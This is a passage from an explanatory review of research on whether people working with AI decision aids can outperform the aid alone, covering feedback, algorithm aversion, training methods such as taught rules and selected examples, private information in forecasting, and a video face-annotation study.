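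The evidence from forecasting is mixed. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, researchers used a formula to combine the judgements of people and language models on two forecasting benchmarks, and adding a human made every group of machines more accurate. They attribute the gains to well-calibrated confidence and to people and models getting different questions wrong, and they warn that there may be no such gain when one teammate is vastly better than the other. By contrast, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports that, on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, current models do not naturally meet its conditions for a gain. Prompting a model to make different errors from people had little effect.

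The aid can also lead people to make the same errors it does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring people's accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, because an overall score can stay the same while these two change. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right on 60 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20. With the AI's help, the person is right on 68 of the 80 but only 7 of the 20. Their total is 75 both times, but the number of AI mistakes they could correct has fallen by more than half. Practice that taught people to think like their aid could have the same effect.

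### Information the aid lacks

People are most likely to make different errors from an aid when they have information that the aid lacks. A doctor may notice how a patient walks into the room, which the records don't show, or learn a rare fact that the aid doesn't take into account. Meehl's broken leg is the standard example of such a fact.

Such information can be worth much more than a person's overall accuracy suggests. Amin and colleagues describe a very rare disease that doctors treat only if they are confident of the diagnosis. Suppose the disease affects one patient in 1,000, doctors treat it when its probability exceeds 50%, and a positive finding multiplies the odds by 50. A positive finding from either the AI or a bedside examination would alone raise the probability to only about 5%, so doctors wouldn't treat the patient. If the two findings are independent, together they raise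 the probability to about 71%, and doctors would treat the patient. If both rest on the same blood test, the second finding adds nothing and the probability stays at about 5%.

Amin and colleagues use the term *information overlap* for the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In their model, if there is little overlap, a team can still outperform a moderately good AI even when the person counts shared evidence twice, but a sufficiently good AI does better alone. If there is a lot of overlap, the team is never the best choice, and the person should decide alone until the AI is strong enough to do so instead. In every version of the model, automation alone eventually wins if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Better use of the AI postpones that point, so training has a clear purpose even in a model this unfavorable to teams.

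An organisation can estimate how much its own staff could add before it pays for any training. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only past cases with known outcomes, the AI's predictions and people's independent decisions. Analysts fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the AI's prediction alone, and a second that also uses the human decision. For each case, they find the best decision based on each model, then score both sets of decisions against the actual outcomes. The difference between the two scores is the most that the human decisions could add to the AI's predictions, however anyone combined them. If it is close to zero, there is little to gain from teaching people when to override the AI.

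The estimate depends on the accuracy of the statistical models behind it, and it can miss rare exceptions if the past cases contain too few of them. It also counts only information that already influences people's decisions. A doctor may hear something important from a patient but never act on it, so her past diagnoses don't reflect it. Guo and colleagues can also measure the value of such unused information if someone has recorded it. When that value is large, the estimate understates what people could add if they learned to use the information only they have.

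## What people learn from practice with an aid

People who use an aid repeatedly could learn how reliable it is overall, how reliable they are, and which kinds of cases they and the aid each get wrong. Knowing both overall reliabilities is enough to match an aid that is more reliable than they are, and perhaps to beat it slightly. To gain more, they would have to recognise the cases that the aid tends to get wrong and they tend to get right.

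Experiments suggest that practice can teach people to follow a good aid more often, provided they see the correct answers. There is little evidence that practice corrects people's view of their own ability or teaches them which of the aid's answers to reject.

### How feedback can lead people away from a good rule

Some older research found that feedback did harm. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, who ran the baseball experiment in 1986, also asked people to predict from students' grades which of 20 students had won honours. According to *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), some participants received a formula that was right 70% of the time, with a warning that it would be hard to beat. Participants who earned nothing for accuracy generally used the formula and were right 66% of the time. Those paid for correct predictions tended to abandon it and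 were right only 63% of the time.

Occasional departures from the formula are enough to produce scores like these. Someone who followed it for four students in five and tossed a coin for the rest would average 66%, or about 63% if they followed it for only two in three.

*Education Increases Decision-rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2022) cites this research as evidence that outcome feedback makes people's predictions less consistent, and therefore less accurate, when the outcome depends partly on chance. A formula that is right 70% of the time will misjudge about six of the 20 students. After each miss, people may look for something the formula overlooked and change their approach to the next student. In this experiment there was nothing to find, because the researchers had generated the data so that all the information outside the formula was random.

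That design limits what the result can show about real work because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, nobody could have beaten the formula, whereas a doctor or recruiter may have useful information that the formula lacks. The effect of payment is also uncertain. Camerer and Hogarth mention a similar result for predictions of bond ratings, but they expect many of the studies in which incentives did harm to be controversial and encourage researchers to repeat them. When Neumann and colleagues used real data, incentives slightly increased people's use of the rule.

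Camerer and Hogarth note that people should sometimes accept worse results for a while to learn a better method, which can justify trying alternatives to a rule. But people who see the correct answer after every case can test their own judgment without overriding the aid. They can decide what they would have answered, accept the aid's answer, and then compare both with the correct one.

### Why one visible error can count for so much

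*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people saw a statistical model, a human, both or neither make forecasts. Participants then chose whether to tie their earnings to the model's future forecasts or the human's. They were especially reluctant to choose the model after seeing it perform, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The same mistake reduced people's confidence in the model faster than their confidence in the human.

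*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes one explanation, which the psychologist Hillel Einhorn gave in 1986. In his account, people accept that a formula will make some errors, but they believe a human could avoid them. They therefore see an error by the formula as a reason to switch to a human, even though the human would make more errors on the same cases.

How people experience feedback may strengthen this impression. Someone who accepts an aid's wrong answer after privately favouring the right one can easily see that they would have been right without it, but someone who accepts a correct answer isn't reminded that they might have been wrong alone.

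Participants in these five studies chose to rely entirely on either the model or a person. They did not review the model's forecasts one at a time, so the studies don't show how an error affects later overrides. In an experiment that assigned feedback at random, people who kept receiving it followed a good aid more.

### A randomised test of feedback

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. Each product appeared as a picture of vertical bars, which tended to differ in length between faulty and intact products. Participants decided whether to pass the product or reject it. They gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a lottery.

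Half the students worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half with one that was right 70% of the time. The aid showed "Pass" or "Sort out" one second after each picture appeared. All the students first did 60 practice trials and 60 scored trials alone, then 80 practice trials and 200 scored trials with the aid. Everyone received feedback during practice, but only a randomly chosen half of each group received it during the scored trials.

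The table gives sensitivity (d') with the approximate percentage correct in brackets, calculated for a person with no bias towards either answer.

| | Aid alone | People alone | Team with continued feedback | Team without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 2.6 (90%) | 1.79 (81%) | 2.48 (89%) | 2.00 (84%) |
| Weaker aid | 1.05 (70%) | 1.79 (81%) | 1.61 (79%) | 1.60 (79%) |

With the better aid, continued feedback removed most of the shortfall. In 200 decisions, the aid would make about 20 errors, the team with feedback 21 or 22, and the team without it about 32. With only 20 people in each group, chance could almost account for the difference between the first two figures. The experiment assigned people to groups at random, which the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues did not, and it supports their claim that feedback matters. But feedback only brought people close to the better aid's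 performance and did not help them outperform it.

The students who stopped receiving feedback had done 80 aided trials with it, but they performed little better than people without an aid, and the difference was not statistically significant. Either those 80 trials taught them too little or they didn't keep to what they had learned. Continued feedback may work partly as a reminder, in which case an organisation would lose some of the benefit once it stopped telling people the correct answers. The published results are averages over all 200 scored trials, so they do not show whether the students with feedback improved gradually or were better from the start.

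Wiczorek and Meyer also measured how far each student's cutoff moved in response to the aid's advice. Someone with a d' of 1.79 and a 90% reliable aid should move it by about 1.2 standard deviations, according to the formula for the best shift. Students with continued feedback moved it by 1.1 after "Sort out" and 1.2 after "Pass", almost exactly the right amount. Those without feedback moved it by 0.8 and 0.6, roughly half as far as they should have, like the people in the mineral-sorting experiments.

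Students with continued feedback had learned, on average, how much weight the aid deserved. If each of them had applied that weight consistently, they would have been right about 92% of the time and beaten the aid, but they were right only 89% of the time. Part of the shortfall probably arose because some students moved their cutoff much less than the average and others much more. Students may also have varied their cutoff from one product to the next, or looked at the bars less carefully once the aid had answered. The estimates of the cutoff are rough, because each student saw only about ten faulty products among the hundred that the aid passed.

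The results with the weaker aid were similar. Students using it were less accurate than people working alone, and feedback made no difference. Wiczorek and Meyer say that the students should have ignored this aid, though in principle they could have gained two or three points by using it a little, if its errors were independent of theirs. Those who continued to receive feedback gave the aid about the right weight on average, yet lost accuracy by using it. This is further evidence that a person can learn roughly how much to rely on an aid without learning when to rely on it.

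### Trust and self-confidence

The experiment also tested the common theory that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Feedback did not raise trust in a good aid or lower excessive self-confidence, the two ways it should work on this theory. Students rated their trust in the better aid at about 3.4 out of 5 with continued feedback and 3.3 without it. After the trials they did alone, both groups rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 3.4.

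The students' behaviour had therefore changed without a matching change in what they said about the aid. However, those who reported more trust after practice tended to reach higher sensitivity with the aid later (a correlation of 0.32). Self-confidence predicted neither reliance nor sensitivity. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that overconfidence is probably not the main reason people underuse a good aid. They suggest that people told to do a job with an assistant feel they should both accept some of its help and contribute something themselves, whether or not this improves the result.

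Other research gives overconfidence a larger role. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look up the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom did, and they were highly overconfident and less accurate than the equation.

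If people rarely consult an aid because they trust their own judgement, they have little chance to discover how good the aid is.

Working with an aid can also make it harder for people to learn how often they would be right without it. Feedback such as "you were right" applies to the final decision, and if the aid answered first, the person may never have formed their own answer. In the quality-control experiment, confidence after the aided trials was highest among students with the better aid and continued feedback, at 4 out of 5. Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that this rating probably mixes confidence in oneself with confidence in the aid. Someone who confuses the two at work could become more willing to override the aid because of successes that were largely due to it.

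### Finding the hostile ship

Practice with an aid could also improve people's skill at the task itself. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, using a simulated naval display and 126 online participants. Each participant moved their own ship step by step and watched six others. One was hostile, either "hunting" the participant's ship by approaching it or "shadowing" it by copying its moves. The other five moved independently. About a quarter of all movements were random, so participants had to watch several moves before they could be confident.

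Participants could stop after five moves or continue for up to 35, and then had to name the hostile ship and its behaviour. They learned whether they were correct but not why. They did eight trials alone and 16 with an aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship from the sixth move onwards, then two more alone. The session took about 45 minutes.

Participants' accuracy rose from about 50% without the aid to 75% with it, but the aid alone was right 87% of the time. The 12-point difference probably exaggerates how far participants fell short of the aid, because the aid only had to highlight the right ship, while participants also had to name its behaviour. Once they had chosen the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. If a trial was scored as correct only when they got both right, they found the right ship about 81% of the time, some six points below the aid.

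The participants could tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice to some extent. They followed it 71% of the time when it was wrong and about 89% of the time when it was right (calculated from the overall rate). But the aid was right so often that, even though they rejected only about 11% of its correct advice, they overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. Accuracy increased at most slightly within each block of trials, so there is little sign that participants became better at using the aid.

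When the aid disappeared for the last two trials, accuracy fell to about 45%, significantly below its level at the start. Patton and colleagues had hoped the aid would free people to study how a hostile ship behaves. They suggest tracking all the movements left people too little mental capacity to learn.

Sixteen trials with the aid did not make people better at finding hostile ships. The experiment can't show that the aid prevented learning, because two trials per person are too few to measure skill well and no group practised for the whole session without the aid. People may also have picked up a habit of stopping too soon. They made about 16 moves per trial with the aid and 20 without it, but only about 17 in the last two trials, and people who made more moves were generally more accurate.

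Stopping early also made the aid less accurate, because its answer depended on the evidence the participant had collected. In simulations, the aid reached about 94% accuracy after around 24 moves.

In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) gave people experience of this better way of working. In a similar ship-tracking task, they first required participants to collect a lot of evidence and use a machine-learning aid, then let them decide how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid. Participants then collected less evidence and used the aid less often, but they were still more accurate than on trials without the aid.

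This lies between practice and training, because the researchers imposed good habits without explaining when the aid would fail. They call it a promising direction for achieving synergy, but so far they have shown a gain only over unaided work. The habits also weakened as soon as people were free to drop them.

### Why a good aid gives few lessons

If an aid is right 93% of the time, users will see an average of about two errors in 30 trials, and about one user in nine will see none. The next table shows how quickly users lose chances to learn from errors as aids improve. The last column gives the average number of trials needed to see 20 errors, which is still a modest number for finding a pattern.

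| Reliability of the aid | Errors expected in 30 trials | Chance of seeing none | Trials for 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4.5 | 1% | 133 |
| 93% | 2.1 | 11% | 286 |
| 96% | 1.2 | 29% | 500 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 2,000 |

In the hostile-ship experiment, an 87% accurate aid and 16 trials also gave each person only about two errors to learn from.

An aid's error can teach a person when to override it only if the person would have been right. If both would have been wrong, the error shows only that the case was difficult. Suppose a person who is right 84% of the time works with the 93%-accurate aid, and the two make errors independently. In 30 trials they will disagree about six times, with the aid right in four or five of those cases and the person right in one or two. That may be enough for the person to learn that the aid usually wins, but it is far too few cases to learn which disagreements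 the person should win.

This difference could explain why feedback helped the quality-control students follow the better aid but did not help them reliably outperform it. Every disagreement gives people some evidence about which partner is more accurate overall. To learn which cases to override, they have to rely on the aid's errors, which are much fewer and are spread across different kinds of case.

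For example, an aid that is 93% reliable overall might be right on 90% of one kind of case and 96% of another, equally common kind. After 30 trials, about 40% of users will have seen at least as many errors on the kind that the aid handles better. These users will have no reason to tell the two kinds apart, or will have reason to distrust the wrong one. After 100 trials, this will still be true of about one user in six. Real cases differ in many more ways, and nobody tells the user which differences to watch.

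Seeing more of an aid's errors early does not necessarily help. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?* (Kneeland and Houpt, 2021), participants judged lengths under time pressure with a reliable but imperfect aid. Some saw the aid fail during training, and some had incentives to perform well. The researchers expected that either might lead people to check both the aid and the evidence before deciding. In every condition, however, people seemed to base each decision on only one of these, possibly alternating between them. The time pressure may have encouraged this, and people with more time could respond differently.

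Seeing many errors also doesn't guarantee that people will learn when to distrust an aid. The quality-control students with the better aid saw about 28 errors over their 280 aided trials, and those with continued feedback learned of every one. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that immediate and accurate feedback produces expertise only if the task is predictable. The same applies to predicting an aid's mistakes. If a simulated aid makes its errors at random, practice can't teach users which kinds of cases it gets wrong, so they can only use the strength of their own evidence to decide whether to trust it.

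*Learning from Feedback* notes that researchers have long recognised that outcome feedback is ambiguous and even misleading. An aid's wrong answer may reflect a recurring weakness or a one-off combination of facts. Users who treat every error as a sign of weakness will start rejecting correct answers on similar cases, while those who dismiss every error as chance will miss the real weaknesses. Neumann and colleagues report that people who predict others' performance believe, wrongly, that they can learn from their errors and recognise when to override a rule.

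A user who handled 30 cases a day with a 99% accurate aid would need more than three months of work to see 20 errors, even if someone checked every answer. If the developers replaced the model during that time, some of what the user had learned might no longer be true.

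## What deliberate training has achieved

A trainer can spare users much of this wait. An organisation that has checked 10,000 answers from a 99% accurate aid has about 100 errors on file. A trainer can look for patterns in these errors and show a new user in an hour what would take the user more than a year to notice alone. Berger and colleagues expect such guidance to help most when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases, because people then have to learn when to take the AI's advice over their own judgement.

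Training can teach people where the aid fails, how to depart from its answers, or just to be more wary of them. Most studies compare trained people with untrained people, so they can find a large benefit even if the trained team is less accurate than automation alone.

### Teaching from selected examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people decide whether to trust an aid on a new case by recalling similar ones. Under this assumption, people answer for themselves if the aid did badly on those cases, and fall back on habit if they recall none. A few well-chosen examples could therefore change people's decisions on many cases.

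A program picks the examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would prevent the most remaining errors if the person applied its lesson to all sufficiently similar cases. The researchers prove that, if each lesson is correct for every case it covers, this method achieves at least 63% of the largest improvement possible with the same number of examples.

The first test of the method used a simulated person who sorted photographs into ten classes. This simulated person was perfect on six classes, guessed on the other four and applied every lesson correctly. Four examples raised the team's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, compared with about 90.5% for the AI alone.

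Real people learned much less. The researchers taught 50 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI. The questions fell into 11 topics, including music, films and soccer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Each worker had nine lessons, which all followed the same steps:

1. The worker answers a question or hands it to the AI, without seeing the AI's answer.
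2. The worker sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether handing the question over was the better choice.
3. The worker sees two contrasting questions that show where the lesson stops applying, and ten words typical of the questions it covers.
4. The worker writes down a rule, ideally of the form "the AI is good at music".

The workers then took a 15-question test without feedback, but with their own rules on display. A second group of 50 had no lessons but could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding whether to use it. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched the correct answer. The taught group averaged 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6, so the lessons roughly made up for not seeing the AI's answers.

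The AI alone scored only 46.7%, because the researchers had chosen seven questions that it would get right and eight that it would get wrong. Both groups scored higher, but the study did not test people without the AI, so it cannot show synergy.

The taught workers were also far from making the best use of the AI. If they had handed over exactly the seven questions it could answer and scored 60 on the other eight, they would have averaged about 79. The AI scored 50.7 on the questions they did hand over, hardly better than the 46.7 expected from choosing questions at random. On the questions they kept, the taught workers scored 67.6, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group.

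Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote accurate rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. Workers with accurate rules averaged 62.8 and the rest 53.5, but this may be because careful readers both wrote better rules and gave better answers. Even workers with accurate rules often ignored them, and the AI scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed to it.

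On two topics that the lessons had not covered, the taught group scored 70.9 and the untaught group 72.9, so the lessons did not seem to help with new topics. This is unsurprising, since the AI's record on one topic could not be predicted from its record on another.

### Teaching rules in plain language

If half of trainees cannot work out the right rule, a trainer could give it to them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had a computer find the rules and put them into words (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023).

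The researchers first recorded how 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, alone and with an AI that detects objects. A program then grouped similar photographs and searched for groups in which people would gain most by changing when they used the AI. It searched for these gains rather than only for the AI's weaknesses, because people gain nothing from a lesson about a weakness they already allow for. Within each group, a minimum share of the photographs had to call for the same choice, either using the AI or ignoring it.

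Next, a language model described each group. The program checked the description by finding a photograph outside the group that fitted it and one inside that did not, and the model then revised the description. In one example, the model first described a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After the program found a busy city street that resembled this, the model added that the highway had little traffic.

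Trainees judged one photograph from each group, with the AI's output in view, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the description of the group, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on such photographs. At the end, they repeated the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers ran the same kind of training for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, where GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, provided answers and one-sentence explanations. Each condition had about 50 online participants, who judged 20 photographs or answered 15 questions. All participants, trained or not, first saw a card with general facts about the AI. The card for the traffic-light task, for example, listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four.

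| | Traffic lights | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Untrained team | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Trained team | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Trained team, with advice shown during the test | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Untrained team, with advice shown during the test | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic lights, the untrained team scored slightly below the AI and the trained team scored 3.6 points above it. The 5.4-point difference between the teams was statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the trained team was better than the AI alone, but their published margins of error suggest that chance would produce a 3.6-point lead only about once or twice in 100 such experiments. The trained team's lead over people alone is less certain, since chance would produce one that large about once in 20 experiments. Neither figure accounts for the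 number of conditions tried, so this is promising evidence of synergy but needs repeating.

This result also comes from a favourable case, because the people and the AI were almost equally accurate. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two would be right on about 95% of the photographs, but nobody could always tell which one to believe. Meyer and Kuchar's rule for yes/no aids gives a more realistic limit of about 85% for the team's accuracy. The trainees achieved a little over half of the gain over the AI alone that this limit allows.

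It is less clear which part of the training helped. Another 50 people practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different program, without descriptions or advice. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than the untrained team. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the full training was not just due to familiarity with the task. But the 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups could also be due to chance, so practice with feedback may have provided much of the benefit.

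Showing the advice again during the test did not help. The trainees judged some photographs with the advice and some without it. With it, they pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 67% of photographs, compared with 26% without it, but their accuracy fell to 79.9%, close to the AI's own. This drop could be chance too, but there is no sign that following the AI more often made the trainees better at choosing when to follow it.

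The academic questions are closer to the usual problem, because the AI was 20 points more accurate than the people. The untrained team did about as well as the AI, and training added nothing. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations had already helped people recognise its mistakes, since many of the explanations stated that the question lacked enough information to answer. If so, training might be more useful with an AI that explains its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, but this experiment cannot show that.

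In both studies by Mozannar and colleagues, the test came right after the lessons, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted. If developers replace the AI, trainers have to find the new one's weaknesses and check how people use it before writing new lessons.

### Explanations and guided practice

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, studied a task in which the situation changes as the operator works. As the title indicates, teams did better when operators received an explanation of the AI's weaknesses. This supports teaching people where an aid fails, but it does not show that the teams outperformed the AI alone.

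Reading about an aid can also help people learn to work with it sooner. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a fast-paced surveillance and reconnaissance task with an AI partner. Beforehand, some read documentation about the partner, some practised with it, and some had no preparation. People with either kind of preparation developed sophisticated strategies sooner than those without, but the others may catch up with time. The most valuable information covered how the AI made decisions and what it did better or worse than a human.

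People may need guidance in how to practise when both the task and the AI are new. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of learning an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Some participants received early guidance on how to use the AI's help, while others learned at their own pace. The guided participants worked with the AI much more robustly and tended to score higher. It also matters whether people keep up good habits after the guidance ends. Participants in the ship-tracking experiment by Patton and colleagues partly dropped theirs as soon as they could.

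### Departing from the algorithm only for a reason

People who predict a quantity, such as next week's sales, can do more than accept or reject an algorithm's answer, because they can also choose a number in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people do this in the same way every time. They call the habit *naive advice weighting*:

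final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction,

where w is the weight people give to their own prediction. The habit is naive because w stays the same whether or not they have *private information*, meaning useful information that the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a shop manager always averages her prediction with the algorithm's, so w is 0.5. For most products, she has no private information, and her prediction differs from the algorithm's only because she is less accurate. For one product, she knows that a nearby festival will add 60 sales, and the algorithm has no data about the festival.

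| | Ordinary product | Festival product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 140 | 160 |
| Midpoint | 120 | 130 |
| Algorithm's prediction, adjusted only for the festival | 100 | 160 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 160 |

The midpoint gives the manager too much influence on the ordinary product and too little on the festival product. If nine products in ten are ordinary, her average error is 21 sales, compared with 6 for the algorithm alone. A smaller w would reduce her errors on ordinary products but increase them on the festival product, and in this example no fixed weight beats the algorithm. She would make no errors if she started from the algorithm's prediction and changed it only for the festival. Real algorithms and managers are never this accurate, but a fixed weight has the same problem.

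In the first experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended towards naive weighting, following the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they did not. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The second experiment tested *feature transparency*, telling people what information the algorithm uses, though not necessarily how it uses it. This reduced prediction error by 25%, probably because people cannot know which of their information is private until they know what the algorithm already takes into account. If the shop's algorithm already had data about the festival, the manager would count it twice by adding another 60 sales.

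In the third experiment, the researchers tried to break participants' habit of averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's, and to get them to depart from the algorithm's predictions only because of private information. This reduced prediction error by 34%.

The third experiment comes close to the study of selective overriding that Grove and Meehl found missing in 1996, although it involved sales rather than patients. It suggests that people can learn to stop overriding a formula out of inconsistency while still overriding it when they know a fact it lacks.

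A designer can also build this lesson into the question that people answer. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own prediction. It proves, using mathematical models, that this leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The manager's direct prediction includes her mistakes about ordinary sales as well as her knowledge of the festival, but her answer to the new question should be zero for every ordinary product.

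The 25% and 34% reductions in error don't show whether people became more accurate than the algorithm, because that depends on their original error. A 25% reduction makes a team more accurate than the algorithm only if its original error was less than 1.33 times the algorithm's, and a 34% reduction only if it was less than about 1.5 times. The manager, whose average error was 3.5 times the algorithm's, would still have more than twice the algorithm's error after either reduction.

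### Teaching people to be wary

Another kind of training prepares people for possible errors by the aid but doesn't tell them where it is weak. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more information before accepting its advice. Seeing an aid fail during training had no such effect on Kneeland and Houpt's participants, perhaps because they worked under time pressure.

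Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested training against automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation instead of looking for evidence. They compared two-person crews with people working alone. The training made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but they still failed to notice events that the aid had missed. One likely reason is that wrong advice gives people something to check, but when an aid gives no alert, they notice a problem only if they are already watching for it.

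Wariness can also lower accuracy by leading people to reject correct advice. In 1,000 cases, a 93% accurate aid gives about 70 wrong answers and 930 right ones. If training leads people to correct 14 more of the wrong answers (20%) but also to overturn 14 more of the right ones (1.5%), the team is no more accurate than before.

A general warning is therefore a poor remedy for teams that perform worse than a good aid alone, because they already reject too many of its correct answers. It may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a correct one. Training people to check more thoroughly, without making them more likely to disagree, could avoid increasing these wrong rejections. Researchers would have to count both the wrong rejections and the errors people catch to find out whether it does.

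### Trained teams compared with automation alone

Untrained and trained scores in the table come from different groups of people. A dash marks a missing figure or test.

| Training | Task | Team without training → with it | Automation alone | Did the trained team pass it? | Retention or transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples (Mozannar and colleagues, 2021) | Questions about passages | 57.6 → 58.2 (untrained group saw the AI's answers) | 46.7 | Yes, but so did the untrained team; no score for people alone | No benefit on two new topics; no delayed test |
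| Rules in plain language (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) | Traffic lights | 77.2% → 82.6% | 79.0% | Yes, by 3.6 points, but without a formal test | No delayed test |
| Rules in plain language (same study) | Academic questions | 75.0% → 74.4% | 72.9% | Slightly ahead with or without training | No delayed test |
| Explaining weaknesses (Rieger and colleagues) | Dynamic control | Improved | — | Not shown | — |
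| Documentation or practice (Bowers and colleagues) | Surveillance | Developed strategies sooner | — | Not shown | — |
| Guided practice (Lange and colleagues) | Logistics | Tended to score higher than self-paced learners | — | Not shown | — |
| Feature transparency (Balakrishnan and colleagues) | Demand prediction | Error 25% lower | — | Not shown | — |
| Using only private information (same study) | Demand prediction | Error 34% lower | — | Not shown | — |
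| Experience of failures (Bahner and colleagues) | Fault diagnosis | Checked advice more | — | Not shown | — |
| Training against automation bias (Skitka and colleagues) | Monitoring with an automated aid | Accepted less wrong advice; missed as many events | — | Not shown | — |

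## What long experience in real work shows

People who use an aid every working day see far more of its errors than participants in a laboratory session do. To find out whether they learn to outperform it, researchers need records of both the aid's output and the professional's final decision on each case. Such records exist for a group of video annotators who worked with an AI for two to three weeks, and for weather forecasters, who have revised computer predictions for decades.

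### Video annotators

An organisation may have to blur every face in a video before sharing it, because a face missed in a single frame can identify that person throughout the video. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) describes a study in which 78 professional annotators marked the faces in 36 half-minute recordings of indoor social activities. The annotators had 21 months' experience on average and already knew the software. Together they logged 3,466 hours, or about 44 each.

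For the first 24 videos, a third of the annotators drew all the boxes round faces themselves. The others started from boxes drawn by one of two AIs. Both AIs used the same face detector, which gives each possible face a confidence between 0 and 1. The *restrained* AI kept only faces with a confidence of at least 0.8. The *zealous* AI kept anything from 0.01 upwards, then deleted duplicates and any face it had tracked for fewer than 10 frames. The restrained AI therefore missed more faces, and the zealous AI boxed more things that were not faces.

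Missed faces lower *recall*, the share of real faces that have a box. False boxes lower *precision*, the share of boxes that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For example, an AI with 98% precision and 85% recall has the same F1 score, 91%, as an AI with 85% precision and 98% recall.

| Who marked the faces | AI alone (F1) | Final result (F1) | Time per video |
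|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | — | 94.5% | 1.05 hours |
| People with the restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 hours |
| People with the zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 hours |

Both teams achieved synergy, finishing 3.5 and 5.9 points above their AIs and more than two points above people working alone. But people alone were already more accurate than either AI, as in the clinical studies where teams of doctors succeeded. The result shows that synergy can occur in paid professional work, but not that experienced people can beat an aid that is better than they are.

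Xu and colleagues also created the answer key by merging the annotators' own submissions into a consensus, which an expert then reviewed. This may have made the teams look better compared with the AIs alone.

The zealous AI suited this task because it marked too much, and people can delete a false box much faster than they can add a missing one. The software links boxes from frame to frame, so an annotator can remove a false face from the whole video with two clicks. To add a missing face, they have to draw a box and adjust it as the face moves, which takes longer the more frames there are. Users of the zealous AI started from less accurate boxes but matched the other team's final accuracy in 20% less time, with significantly higher recall. They saved no time on videos with about one face per frame, which people could already annotate quickly by hand.

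Deleting a false box is a correct override, and an unusually easy one to get right. Someone who sees a box around a lamp knows the AI is wrong, even without knowing how often it makes that mistake. Participants in the mineral-sorting task had only an uncertain impression to weigh against the aid's answer. Xu and colleagues expect the opposite design to work better in tasks where false detections take longer to correct than missed ones.

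It is less clear whether the annotators became better at using the AI. The results are averages over all 24 videos, and the researchers built the answer key only after the study, so nobody could score the annotators against it as they worked. General experience seems to have helped annotators benefit from the restrained AI. Among those with more than about 17 months' experience, annotators using it had higher recall than those working without AI. Among less experienced annotators, only the zealous AI made a clear difference.

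### Forecasters and computer guidance

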